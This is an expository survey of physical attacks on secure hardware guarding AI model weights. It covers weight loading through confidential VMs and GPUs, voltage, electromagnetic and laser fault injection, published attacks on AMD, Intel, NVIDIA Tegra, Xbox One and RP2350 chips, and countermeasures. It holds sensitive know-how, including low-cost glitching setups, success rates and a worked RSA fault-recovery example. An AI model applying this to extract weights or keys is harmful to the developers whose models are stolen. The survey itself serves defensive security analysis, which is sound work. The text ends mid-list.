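# Physical attacks on secure hardware that protects AI model weights

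## Where model weights and their keys sit in hardware

A physical attack on secure hardware acts on the device itself, through its power supply, connectors, memory bus or silicon, to extract a secret or change what a chip computes. Makers of smart cards and game consoles have dealt with such attacks for decades. These attacks now matter to AI companies, which increasingly use secure hardware to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it can do.

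RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused on protecting weights because they are the product of everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

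Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and traffic on networks. Weights are harder to protect during computation, because the processor has to multiply by the unencrypted weights. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read them from memory while the computation runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In data centres, a TEE usually encloses a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

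### From the disk to the accelerator

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If its owner wants to run it on a rented server with eight NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the accelerators that commonly run large models), the file on the server's disks is encrypted with a storage key. The owner keeps that key elsewhere, typically in a key-management service backed by a hardened appliance. A smaller device for the same purpose is the secure element, a separate chip built to store keys and resist physical attack, which is used in payment cards and phones. At this stage the server holds neither the plaintext nor the key, so someone who steals the disks can't read the weights.

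When the server starts, its security depends on a root of trust, a small component, usually with code fixed in silicon, that every later security check assumes is working correctly. On AMD server processors, the root of trust is the Secure Processor, a small core that boots before the main ones. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how it generates a fresh memory key for each confidential virtual machine and loads that key into the memory controller over a connection that the main cores cannot reach. Data that the virtual machine writes to its private memory then leaves the processor package encrypted. Neither the server's operator nor the tenant sees the memory key.

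The virtual machine still has no secrets worth taking. To get the storage key it must first pass attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which chip it is and what software it runs. The Secure Processor takes a cryptographic hash of the virtual machine's initial image and signs it with a key derived from fuses set during manufacture. The GPU supplies a statement of its own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed that process on NVIDIA's H100 by instrumenting the company's drivers and intercepting its attestation tools:

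1. The factory burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses.
2. At boot the GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key signs the certificate for it.
3. The attestation key signs a report with 64 measurement records.
4. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them stands revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

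If the evidence from both processors passes verification, the owner's key service sends the storage key to the virtual machine, a step called key release. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also places key release after a remote service has checked the CPU's and GPU's evidence together. In a common design, the virtual machine includes a newly generated public key in its attestation. The service encrypts the storage key with that public key, so the operator relaying the reply cannot read the storage key.

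The virtual machine can now read the file and decrypt it. The weights then appear in plaintext for the first time on the server, in the CPU's cores and caches. The memory modules beside the CPU hold the same weights encrypted with the virtual machine's memory key.

Next the weights must cross PCIe, the expansion bus between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by intercepting traffic on PCIe and memory buses, so this link needs its own keys. The driver inside the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 session keys from it, 32 of which serve the engines that copy bulk data. The driver encrypts the weights under a session key and puts them in a staging buffer (NVIDIA's term is "bounce buffer") in shared memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks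 that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies 256-bit AES-GCM encryption with a counter that advances at each message. Identical data therefore produces different ciphertext each time it crosses the bus, and a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

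NVIDIA's software for moving user data is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw it request the copy-engine keys and inferred the rest of the weights' route from that. Their inference is well-founded, but there is no public specification to check it against.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second over the encrypted link to one B200, a Blackwell GPU. At that rate, a terabyte of weights takes 100 seconds to load through one link, or about 13 seconds if split evenly across eight. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the weights alone need at least six GPUs.

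During computation, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack inside the accelerator's package, and they are probably in plaintext again there. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of models from GPU memory, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use access controls to restrict which code may read HBM, but the weights stored there are unencrypted. Encryption would slow each memory access, and every pass through the model reads the weights. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory as well, but they measured performance and took the security guarantee as given. Nertney and Mandakolathur instead describe the GPU decrypting data once it reaches protected memory and then processing it.

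### The boundary of GPU confidential computing

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it requires a host processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and they recommend the SEV-SNP version of SEV. The confidential virtual machine on that processor handles the weights before the GPU does and has the privileges to configure the GPU. Breaking the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection too, as Gu and colleagues observe, and an attacker may be able to get the weights without touching the GPU.

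On the GPU side, the main barrier is a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tested it on an H100 by reading all 16 MB of control registers, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matter because NVIDIA does not document most of these registers. The team also found that the GPU's command channel encrypts message contents but leaves queue positions and headers readable. Neither finding exposed weights, but the readable data lets a hostile host follow the pattern of commands and perhaps reorder or drop some.

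NVIDIA also blocks some attacks that require physical access to the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU disables JTAG, a standard debug port that lets engineers halt a chip and read or change its state. At boot, the GPU's fixed code checks the signature on its first firmware. On some boards, a separate root-of-trust controller from the chipmaker Microchip also checks it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope, such as placing an interposer, a board that observes or alters the signals passing through it, on the PCIe or memory bus. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe HBM, and explain that dense multi-layer packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Tapping the copper traces of a circuit board is far easier than tapping the connections between a GPU and the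 memory stacked beside it. Excluding the harder attacks is reasonable on present evidence, but the weights in HBM are not encrypted, so only the packaging protects them from a physical attacker.

NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its video memory outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that the card encrypts traffic to that memory.

NVIDIA's and AMD's designs leave a gap at the memory bus. NVIDIA lists memory-bus interposers among the attacks that confidential computing should defeat, but it leaves encryption of that memory to the CPU maker. Asad and colleagues list the same attack among those that the threat model of AMD's SEV-SNP excludes. In their account, the tenant trusts the cloud company to keep the machine physically secure but not to operate its software. Who should defend against physical attacks remains in dispute.

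Models that span several GPUs add another link to guard, NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. During inference it carries mostly intermediate results, which can reveal a user's data, although software may send weights over it too. Protection here has changed with each generation:

| Generation | Confidential use of several GPUs | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | All eight GPUs of a server go to one virtual machine ("Protected PCIe") | Unencrypted |
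| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted |
| Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted, by vendor and press accounts |

Blackwell only recently gained support for confidential computing across multiple GPUs. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed support for only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, but its later *Hardware-Rooted AI Security* describes encrypted NVLink across eight. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that an operator can divide B300 GPUs into separate confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. The host still runs the control software for the switches that connect the GPUs, and the tenant can check only the fabric health visible from inside the virtual machine. Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware at each end would remove the staging buffers, but Gu and colleagues found that current drivers for both generations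 still depended on them. The first Linux support for link encryption arrived in February 2026.

Operators have little performance reason to leave these protections off. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, well-configured inference on Blackwell lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%.

NVIDIA's technical overview announces that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has the first TEE to cover a full rack. Its Vera CPU closes a gap by supporting confidential computing, unlike its predecessor Grace, which NVIDIA paired with earlier GPUs. NVIDIA's product page lists the platform's chips as in full production, and VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus. Bus encryption does not establish whether the 288 GB of HBM in each Rubin GPU holds plaintext, so the assumption about the inside of the package may well still apply to Rubin.

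### Four things an attacker might want

The path above contains four things worth stealing. They differ in size, location, and what an attacker can do with them.

| Prize | Size | Where it sits | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext weights | About 1 TB in this example | CPU package during loading, HBM while the model runs | The model |
| Storage key | 32 bytes | The owner's key service, and the virtual machine after key release | The model, for anyone who also has the encrypted file |
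| Attestation key | 48 bytes for the type AMD uses | Security processor of the CPU or GPU | The ability to pass off another machine as genuine |
| Control of the root of trust | No fixed size | Boot code and fuses of the chip | The ability to run altered firmware beneath every later check |

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 10¹² bytes, about 31 billion times as much as a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes. Sending the weights out of a building over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, but the key fits in a single network packet, or on a slip of paper as 64 characters. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage to the defender, because large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent, but that advantage does not protect the key.

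The storage key is useless without the encrypted file, so a thief must also copy a terabyte of data. The thief can do this before stealing the key, from a backup or a discarded disk that the owner may guard lightly because its data is encrypted. If the owner discovers the theft and re-encrypts the file under a new key, the old key still decrypts any copy already taken.

The memory key and the PCIe session keys are equally short but last much less time, because the hardware erases them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. A stolen session key is useful only to someone who also recorded the traffic it protected.

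An attacker with an attestation key can forge an attestation and use it to obtain the storage key on their own machine, although the attestation key itself can't decrypt weights. Control of the root of trust is a more serious compromise. The H100 derives its attestation key partly from measurements of the firmware, so an attacker who controls the code that takes those measurements could make the chip attest to firmware it isn't running. A vendor can fix faulty firmware with an update, but not code fixed in silicon.

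### Degrees of physical access

Hardware security engineers sort physical attacks by what they do to the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through power pins, a debug port, an expansion slot or the memory bus. In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package to expose the silicon, often to a laser, but makes no electrical contact with the circuits. An invasive attack makes contact with the circuits, using probe needles or an ion beam, and may ruin the chip. Asad and colleagues use "invasive" more broadly. They classify memory-bus interposition and voltage glitching (briefly disturbing the supply voltage to make a chip compute wrongly) as "invasive physical attacks", although both can leave the package closed.

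What an attacker can do also depends on how much time they have and which machine they can reach. Someone with a few minutes at a running server is close to the plaintext and every live key, but can use only tools that plug in or clip on while it runs. Cutting the power wipes the session keys and soon erases the memory. To fit an interposer under a memory module, the attacker must switch the server off, and the server then needs the owner's service to release the storage key again. The service may release it, because a hash of the software does not cover an extra board on the memory bus.

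An attacker who removes a server and has several days with it can solder, open chip packages and retry failed attempts. But the weights on the disks are encrypted and the temporary keys are gone, so the only secrets left to extract are those in the fuses. The owner is also likely to notice that the server is missing, and can then stop releasing keys to it. Asad and colleagues draw a similar distinction in SEV-SNP's threat model: technicians who can reach hardware that is not running are untrusted, but the host of a running machine is trusted not to attack it physically.

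An attacker who buys a similar chip has unlimited time, no witnesses and as many samples as they can afford, so even destructive methods become practical. The purchased chip has never held the victim's weights, but it contains a genuine attestation key. An attacker who extracts that key may be able to use it against owners even if nobody has touched their servers.

An attacker with access during manufacture or shipping can act before the owner's safeguards are in place. The factory writes the device identity key into the GPU's fuses, so an insider there could in principle copy the key or alter the root of trust. During shipping, an attacker can modify the board around an authentic processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful modification during shipping. A valid attestation is good evidence that the chip is authentic and runs the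 expected firmware, but it gives much weaker assurance about the board the chip is soldered to.

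## Voltage and electromagnetic fault injection

A processor draws its supply voltage from a regulator on the circuit board, which is outside the chip's package and is not measured by attestation. An attacker who controls that voltage can make an authentic chip running authentic firmware compute wrong results. A fault is a wrong value that a chip computes, stores or loads because of a physical disturbance, and fault injection is the deliberate use of such disturbances. The faults described here are temporary: the chip works normally again once the voltage recovers or the machine restarts, so an attacker can keep trying until an error occurs where it is useful.

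### Why a voltage drop produces a wrong value

A processor's clock divides its work into cycles. During each cycle, signals travel through chains of transistors, and at the end registers (small storage cells) capture whatever values have arrived. Designers choose a clock speed at which the slowest chain finishes in time. At a lower supply voltage, less current flows through each transistor, so each one takes longer to switch the next and the chain slows down. *Plundervolt*, a paper on attacking Intel processors through their power controls, notes that at each clock frequency the processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltages.

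At 2 GHz, for example, a cycle lasts 500 picoseconds. Suppose the slowest chain needs 450 picoseconds at the normal voltage, and a voltage drop slows every transistor by 20%. The chain now needs 540 picoseconds, so some bits of the new result have not arrived when the register latches, and it stores the old bits or a mixture of old and new. A chain that normally needs 300 picoseconds now takes 360 and still produces the right value. A small, brief drop (a glitch) can therefore corrupt a few operations while the rest of the program keeps running. A deeper or longer drop corrupts so many operations that the processor crashes.

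The usable voltage range is narrow. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) found about 20 millivolts between the first faults and a crash on two Intel desktop processors. On all three test machines, they made the processor compute 11,403,264 × 24 as 206,569,472, which is exactly 2²⁶ below the correct result of 273,678,336. An identical error on all three would be expected if the same slow chain fails first each time. They also saw processors read an old value from memory just after writing a new one, as though the write had arrived late.

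### Skipping a check and exposing a key

Fault injection has two main uses against secure hardware. An attacker can make a chip skip a security check, or make a cryptographic calculation go wrong so that its output reveals the key.

A firmware signature check ends in a conditional branch, an instruction that sends the processor to different code depending on whether the signature is valid. If a glitch corrupts that instruction or the value it tests, the processor may run firmware it should have rejected. The attacker's code then has the privileges of the genuine firmware, and the attack requires neither a signing key nor a weakness in the signature scheme.

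*On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) shows how a faulty calculation can reveal a key. Its best-known result concerns RSA, a widely used signature scheme. An RSA public key consists of a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The signer raises the message to a private exponent d and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and again taking the remainder, which gives back the message. Someone who learns the two primes can calculate d and sign any message.

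Take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with the message 2. The secret primes are 3 and 11. To save time, many implementations use the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets them work with each prime separately and combine the results:

1. For the prime 3, the calculation 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2.
2. For the prime 11, 128 leaves a remainder of 7.
3. The only number below 33 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 7 when divided by 11 is 29, so the signature is 29.

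Suppose a glitch changes the 7 in step 2 to an 8. The chip combines 2 and 8 and outputs the faulty signature 8. The attacker raises it to the public exponent and subtracts the message, which gives 8³ − 2 = 510. This is a multiple of 3, because the calculation for that prime was correct, but not of 11, because the calculation for 11 was wrong. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 33 is therefore 3, and dividing 33 by 3 gives the other prime.

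Real values of N have hundreds of digits, too many to factor directly, but a computer can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that size almost instantly. Boneh and colleagues showed that a single erroneous signature is enough to break this kind of implementation.

A chip can defend itself by verifying each signature before releasing it. In the example, 8³ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, instead of 2, so the chip would withhold the signature. Verification takes little computation because public exponents are usually small. But it also ends in a conditional branch, which a second glitch could skip.

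### AMD's Secure Processor

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust that holds AMD's attestation keys. They reached the keys by making the processor skip a check. The RSA calculation would not have worked because these are elliptic-curve keys.

The Secure Processor starts from code fixed in silicon. This code reads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, hashes it and compares the hash with a value stored in the silicon. If they match, the Secure Processor uses the key to verify the firmware that it loads next. The researchers put their own public key on the flash chip, along with firmware signed with the matching private key. Normally the comparison fails and the processor stops, but lowering its voltage during the comparison occasionally made it accept the substitute key. The firmware then passed the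 signature check normally, because its signature was valid under that key.

The attackers lowered the voltage by sending their own commands to the regulator that supplies the Secure Processor. They did not need to run code on the target or know the contents of its boot code. They could tell when the check was under way and whether a glitch had worked by watching the processor's reads from the flash chip.

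A failed attempt only forced a reboot. The check runs before the server loads an operating system or a virtual machine, so a crash destroys nothing the attacker wants, and the equipment can reset the chip and try again unattended. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, limited by how soon the board would accept another reset, which allowed more than 1,100 attempts an hour. The equipment cost about $42: $30 for a microcontroller board and $12 for a device to program the flash chip. This excludes the server and the bench instruments the team used for analysis.

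The team tested one EPYC server processor from each of AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, which were all the generations with SEV then on the market. On each processor, the first success came within six hours. They then narrowed the settings around those that had worked:

| Processor generation | Successes in final attempts | Success rate per attempt | Mean wait implied by the rate | Mean wait reported |
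|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Zen 2 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes | Between the other two |
| Zen 3 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes | 46.5 minutes |

The reported average waits do not match the paper's success rates, and for Zen 1 they differ by a factor of two. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that successes were not spread evenly over time, which may explain part of the mismatch and means that an unlucky attacker could wait much longer than the average. The rates for Zen 2 and Zen 3 are based on only six successes each, so the true rates could easily be half or double those reported. This uncertainty is little help to a defender, since a wait five times the longest reported average would still be under four hours.

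The team made far more attempts during its research. It made 486,695 on the Zen 3 processor, which at 3.14 seconds each amounts to nearly 18 days of continuous glitching. An attacker would not have to repeat most of that work. The researchers report preparing the Zen 3 machine for attack, including the search for settings, in under four hours.

Every attempt reboots the server, so this attack cannot take weights that the server is already processing, but it can compromise the next virtual machine that starts there. AMD's firmware has a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory, but only if the tenant allowed debugging at launch. On a Zen 2 server, Buhren and Krachenfels installed altered firmware that ignored the tenant's choice. The server still passes attestation, because the altered firmware does not change the hash of the virtual machine's initial image. An owner's key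 service could then release the storage key to the virtual machine, and the server's operator could read the decrypted weights from memory.

The team also extracted the fused secrets from which the chips' attestation keys are derived. An attacker can use these secrets against other machines without physical access to them. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement on the attack. It cannot rewrite the vulnerable boot code on processors it has already sold.

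### Attacks on Intel's SGX

The first voltage attacks on Intel's processors came from software. *Plundervolt* and, independently, *V0LTpwn* (2019) attacked SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of an application, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Both used a control that lets system software adjust the processor's voltage. The attacker needs full control of the operating system but can work remotely, so physical security doesn't stop them. Intel released updates that disable the voltage control, and it changed SGX's attestation so that a remote party can check that the voltage control is off.

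VoltPillager requires an attacker to open the case. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that sends commands directly to the voltage regulator on the motherboard, bypassing the control that Intel had disabled. The regulator accepted the commands because they carry no authentication. On a machine with Intel's fix in place, the team obtained faulty RSA signatures from an enclave and recovered the private key with the greatest-common-divisor method described above.

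They also attacked an unmodified sample program from Microsoft that encrypts files inside an enclave using AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. They produced a fault in less than 15 seconds. They then recovered the secret key by comparing correct and faulty ciphertexts of the same data, which took about two minutes on 16 processor cores.

Direct access to the regulator gave Chen and colleagues finer control than software allowed. They report that *Plundervolt* needed more than 100,000 repetitions to corrupt a multiplication, whereas VoltPillager needed as few as 1,680. Of 60 runs with the same settings, 53 produced a fault, and three quarters of those faults fell within 300 repetitions of the same point in the loop.

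VoltPillager disturbs a protected program while it runs, so a glitch that drops the voltage too far can freeze the machine. The attack also depends on the program, since the attacker has to make the enclave repeat a useful calculation and then collect the faulty result. Buhren and Krachenfels chose AMD's Secure Processor partly to avoid these problems. Once a glitch has worked there, the attacker can decrypt the memory of any virtual machine, whatever software it runs. VoltPillager has the advantage that, once its device is attached, it can reach keys in use without restarting the machine.

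Intel told Chen and colleagues that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and it took no further action. The researchers objected that many users expected more protection. Microsoft's cloud service advertised SGX as protection against insiders, and much academic work assumed that it would hold against a cloud company with physical access to the server. Chen and colleagues ran their tests on desktop and laptop processors. For servers, *PMFault* (2023) described how to fault or permanently disable the processor through the board's management interfaces. Intel's fix for *Plundervolt* had therefore left a way to change the voltage without opening the case.

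### The Tegra X2 and the Xbox One

Researchers have also glitched roots of trust in cars and game consoles. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a 2016 chip that combines general-purpose processors with a small GPU. Tesla used it for driver assistance and Mercedes for its infotainment system. NVIDIA had left a factory test program in the chip's boot code that loads and runs unsigned software. Fuses disable the program in finished products, and the boot code reads them before deciding whether to start it. The team briefly shorted the supply to ground during that decision, rather than sending commands to a regulator, and the chip started the test program despite the fuses.

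Finding the right moment to trigger the glitch took most of the effort. Trying every moment in the boot sequence once would have taken about 8.5 days, but the team worked out that the fuse check must come near the start, which cut a pass to about eight minutes. The first two successes came after roughly eight hours of searching. Once the researchers narrowed the settings to values close to those that had succeeded, the glitch worked reliably within ten seconds and usually within two. They then copied the protected boot code and keys out of the chip and decrypted NVIDIA's next stage of firmware.

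With a glitch that quick, an attacker could hide a small implant on the board and repeat the attack every time the device starts. NVIDIA reproduced the experiment, confirmed the problem, and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

The original Xbox One, released in 2013, was a harder target. Microsoft had to protect it from its own buyers, who could experiment on it for as long as they liked. TechSpot described the attack that Markus Gaasedelen presented in 2026 as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the boot code had only about 19 KB of executable instructions, and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. Microsoft had also disabled the debug interfaces, restricted which memory the code could use, and added random delays so that attackers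 could not predict when a given instruction would run.

Gaasedelen used two glitches in a single boot. The first made the processor skip the loop that switches on memory protection. The second disrupted the copying of a header from flash memory, so that the processor jumped into data he had supplied. With good settings, each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together in about one attempt in 10,000. To find those settings, he ran campaigns of roughly 100,000 to several million reboots.

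The attacker gained control before the console had checked any signature or derived any key. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports his conclusion that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon. Servers differ from consoles in many ways, but an attacker with enough time could reboot a purchased server processor a million times unattended, just as with a purchased console.

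### Electromagnetic pulses and on-chip regulators

The attacks above all work through the chip's power supply, but an electromagnetic attack needs no electrical contact. The attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a short, strong burst of current through the coil. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the chip's wiring, including the lines that distribute power and clock signals. This briefly disturbs the voltages in that area, so nearby registers may latch wrong values.

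The field from an electromagnetic pulse weakens quickly with distance, so it disturbs one part of the chip more than the rest. A supply glitch affects everything on the same power line, but a pulse over the security processor may leave neighbouring components working. However, the attacker has to find the right position as well as the right moment and strength. Bittner and colleagues describe electromagnetic and laser methods as more accurate than voltage glitching but dependent on comparatively sophisticated equipment. These methods are also harder to turn into an implant that stays in the machine.

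Both Chen and colleagues and Buhren and Krachenfels used the external command link to the voltage regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would remove that link, and Intel did this in its fourth-generation Core processors but later abandoned it. Chen and colleagues note that an on-chip regulator still takes its input from the board, so it has to cope with an attacker who manipulates that input. Even a regulator that did so perfectly would not stop an electromagnetic pulse, which creates the disturbance inside the chip, beyond the regulator. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used electromagnetic faults to bypass secure boot on a Broadcom processor. Neither they nor Buhren and Krachenfels tried this method on their own targets.

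Authenticating the commands sent to an external regulator would help even less, because an attacker could replace the regulator or take over its output without sending it any commands.

### Countermeasures against repeated faults

Glitch detectors, which are common in smart cards, monitor the voltage and can halt or reset the chip. Because some glitches may still get through, other defences are designed to prevent an attack from succeeding with only one. Their value depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

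Suppose that a glitch defeats a check with probability *p*, and that the chip repeats the check so that the attacker needs a separate glitch each time. With *n* checks, the chance of defeating them all in one boot is *p*ⁿ, and the attacker needs 1/*p*ⁿ attempts on average. With the rate and pace that Buhren and Krachenfels measured on Zen 3, the effect would be:

| Separate checks | Average attempts | Average time on one machine |
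|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775 | 41 minutes |
| 2 | About 600,000 | 22 days |
| 3 | About 466 million | 46 years |

A second check would protect a server that an intruder can reach for only a few hours. Someone who has bought the processor can wait three weeks, or spread the work over 20 machines and expect to finish in about a day. A third check would greatly delay even that attacker. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One shows that people will carry out attacks like the one in the second row. The glitches hit different operations rather than a repeated check, but their probabilities multiply in the same way.

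This calculation assumes that the faults are independent, and they may not be. One long glitch might corrupt two adjacent checks, or a corrupted jump might make the processor skip both. Chen and colleagues found that they were highly unlikely to produce the same fault twice in neighbouring instructions, but they said the question needs more study. Each check must also be able to block the attacker on its own. The Tegra X2's boot code checked the same fuse twice, but one glitch was enough to start the test program, because the fuse value that normally blocked it at the first check allowed it at the second.

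Random delays offer less protection. If a delay spreads the check evenly over 100 possible moments, an attacker who cannot see when it ends needs about 100 times as many attempts. With the Zen 3 figures, the average time needed would rise from 41 minutes to almost three days. An attacker who can see when the delay ends needs no extra attempts. Gaasedelen used the console's power consumption and other external signals to time his glitches despite the random delays.

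Programmers can also make individual faults less useful. They can represent "valid" and "invalid" by patterns that differ in many bits, so that flipping one or two does not turn one into the other. They can also check that a loop ran the expected number of times, which is directly relevant to the loop that the Xbox One skipped. The X2 lacked such measures, although NVIDIA evidently knew about them. Bittner and colleagues saw most of them in leaked boot code for the Tegra X1+, an updated version of the X2's predecessor.

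For cryptographic calculations, the equivalent defence is to compute the result twice and compare the answers. Some Infineon smart-card chips run two cores for this purpose, and compilers can duplicate instructions automatically. The slowdown from doing the work twice matters little for a few kilobytes of boot code or an occasional signature, but a company serving a large model would probably not accept it for the model's arithmetic.

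NVIDIA suggested physical barriers for Tegra chips already in use, such as hard epoxy and metal shields over the power connections. These would slow down someone working on a live machine. Bittner and colleagues note that an attacker who has the chip to themselves can move it to a custom board without the barriers.

Another approach is to limit what an attacker gains from a successful glitch. AMD ties the attestation key of an SEV-SNP processor to the version numbers of its firmware, but Buhren and Krachenfels could claim any version once they controlled the Secure Processor. They proposed tying the key to a hash of the firmware instead, so that a processor running an attacker's code would derive a different, useless key. NVIDIA's H100 already does something similar. However, an attacker who gains control inside the boot code before it derives any keys, as Gaasedelen did, might be able to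 substitute the measurements of genuine firmware.

### Newer server processors and accelerators

None of the experiments described here tested an AMD server processor from Zen 4 onwards, an Intel processor with TDX, or an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, so they give no success rate for the hardware most likely to hold a frontier model's weights today. NVIDIA's assurance about countermeasures concerned its Tegra chips, which are a separate product line from its data-centre GPUs.

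The same approach is probably worth trying on the H100, because its signature check on its first firmware is the kind of check that failed on AMD's Secure Processor. High power consumption and fast clocks do not rule out glitching. Chen and colleagues list both among the obstacles to moving glitching attacks from smart cards to full-size processors, and they overcame them with a $30 device.

Some NVIDIA boards have a separate controller that also checks the firmware. A glitch on the GPU's power supply may not affect this controller, so an attacker might have to defeat both chips in the same boot. This would improve security if the two checks are independent, but only a physical test could establish that.

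## Laser fault injection and direct reading of chips

Light can also make a chip compute wrongly. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson used a second-hand camera flash and a microscope to change single bits in the memory of a microcontroller, a small chip that combines a processor with its memory. Attackers now mostly use lasers, which put more light on a smaller spot and can fire at a precise moment.

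### How light causes a fault

A switched-off transistor blocks current because few charges in that part of the silicon are free to move. Each photon of light that the silicon absorbs frees an electron and leaves a gap, called a hole, that behaves like a positive charge. Electric fields inside the transistor pull the electron and hole apart, so a current flows even though the transistor is off. If this current overpowers the transistors that hold a signal steady, the signal changes, and the processor may fetch a wrong instruction or read a 0 where memory holds a 1. The current stops soon after the light does, so the chip usually survives.

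The attacker has to expose the silicon first because the package is opaque. Layers of metal wiring cover the transistors on the front of the chip, so attackers usually work from the back with infrared light. At a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, a photon carries about 1.17 electronvolts of energy, barely more than the 1.12 needed to free an electron in silicon. Silicon absorbs this light only weakly, so enough reaches the transistors on the far side.

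Unlike a voltage glitch, a laser acts on a spot only a few micrometres wide, so it can disturb one block of circuits without triggering a sensor elsewhere on the chip. But the attacker has to open the package without breaking the chip and, as with an electromagnetic pulse, find the right place to aim.

### The RP2350 hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller released in August 2024, is a useful test of these ideas because the company built in defences against glitching and then invited people to defeat them. The chip is far too small to run a large model, but *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen et al., 2025) points out that microcontrollers often provide the root of trust for larger systems.

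Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the contest, in which the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could retrieve a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody managed it, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. In January 2025 it announced four successful attacks and paid the full $20,000 for each. A fifth came from Hextree, a team the company had hired to evaluate the chip.

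The secret was a 128-bit value in one-time-programmable memory, which the owner can write once and never erase. Secure boot prevented the chip from running unsigned firmware, and a lock prevented other software from reading the secret. Glitch detectors could reset the chip if they sensed a disturbance. A redundancy co-processor added random delays, checked that the boot code's steps ran in order, compared values that should match, and halted the chip if they didn't.

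Kévin Courdesses, an independent researcher, defeated secure boot with a single laser fault. The boot code copies firmware from an external flash chip into memory, hashes it, and uses the hash to check the signature. Courdesses loaded unsigned firmware and fired the laser just before the hash calculation. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight*, the fault left an old address in one of the processor's registers, so the hash function read from the external flash connection instead of from memory. Courdesses controlled that connection and used it to supply genuine signed firmware. The signature check passed, and the chip ran the unsigned firmware in memory. Like the attack on AMD's Secure Processor, this one changed the input to the signature check rather than breaking the signature algorithm.

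Courdesses ground away part of the package to expose the back of the silicon. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) reports that he built the laser equipment himself, based on a design for a 3D-printable microscope stage. Keysight estimates that such home-built systems cost less than €1,000. He chose a laser because the chip's glitch detectors catch most voltage glitches. The chip has only four detectors, and IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* concludes that a focused laser should bypass them.

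Three of the other attacks also used faults:

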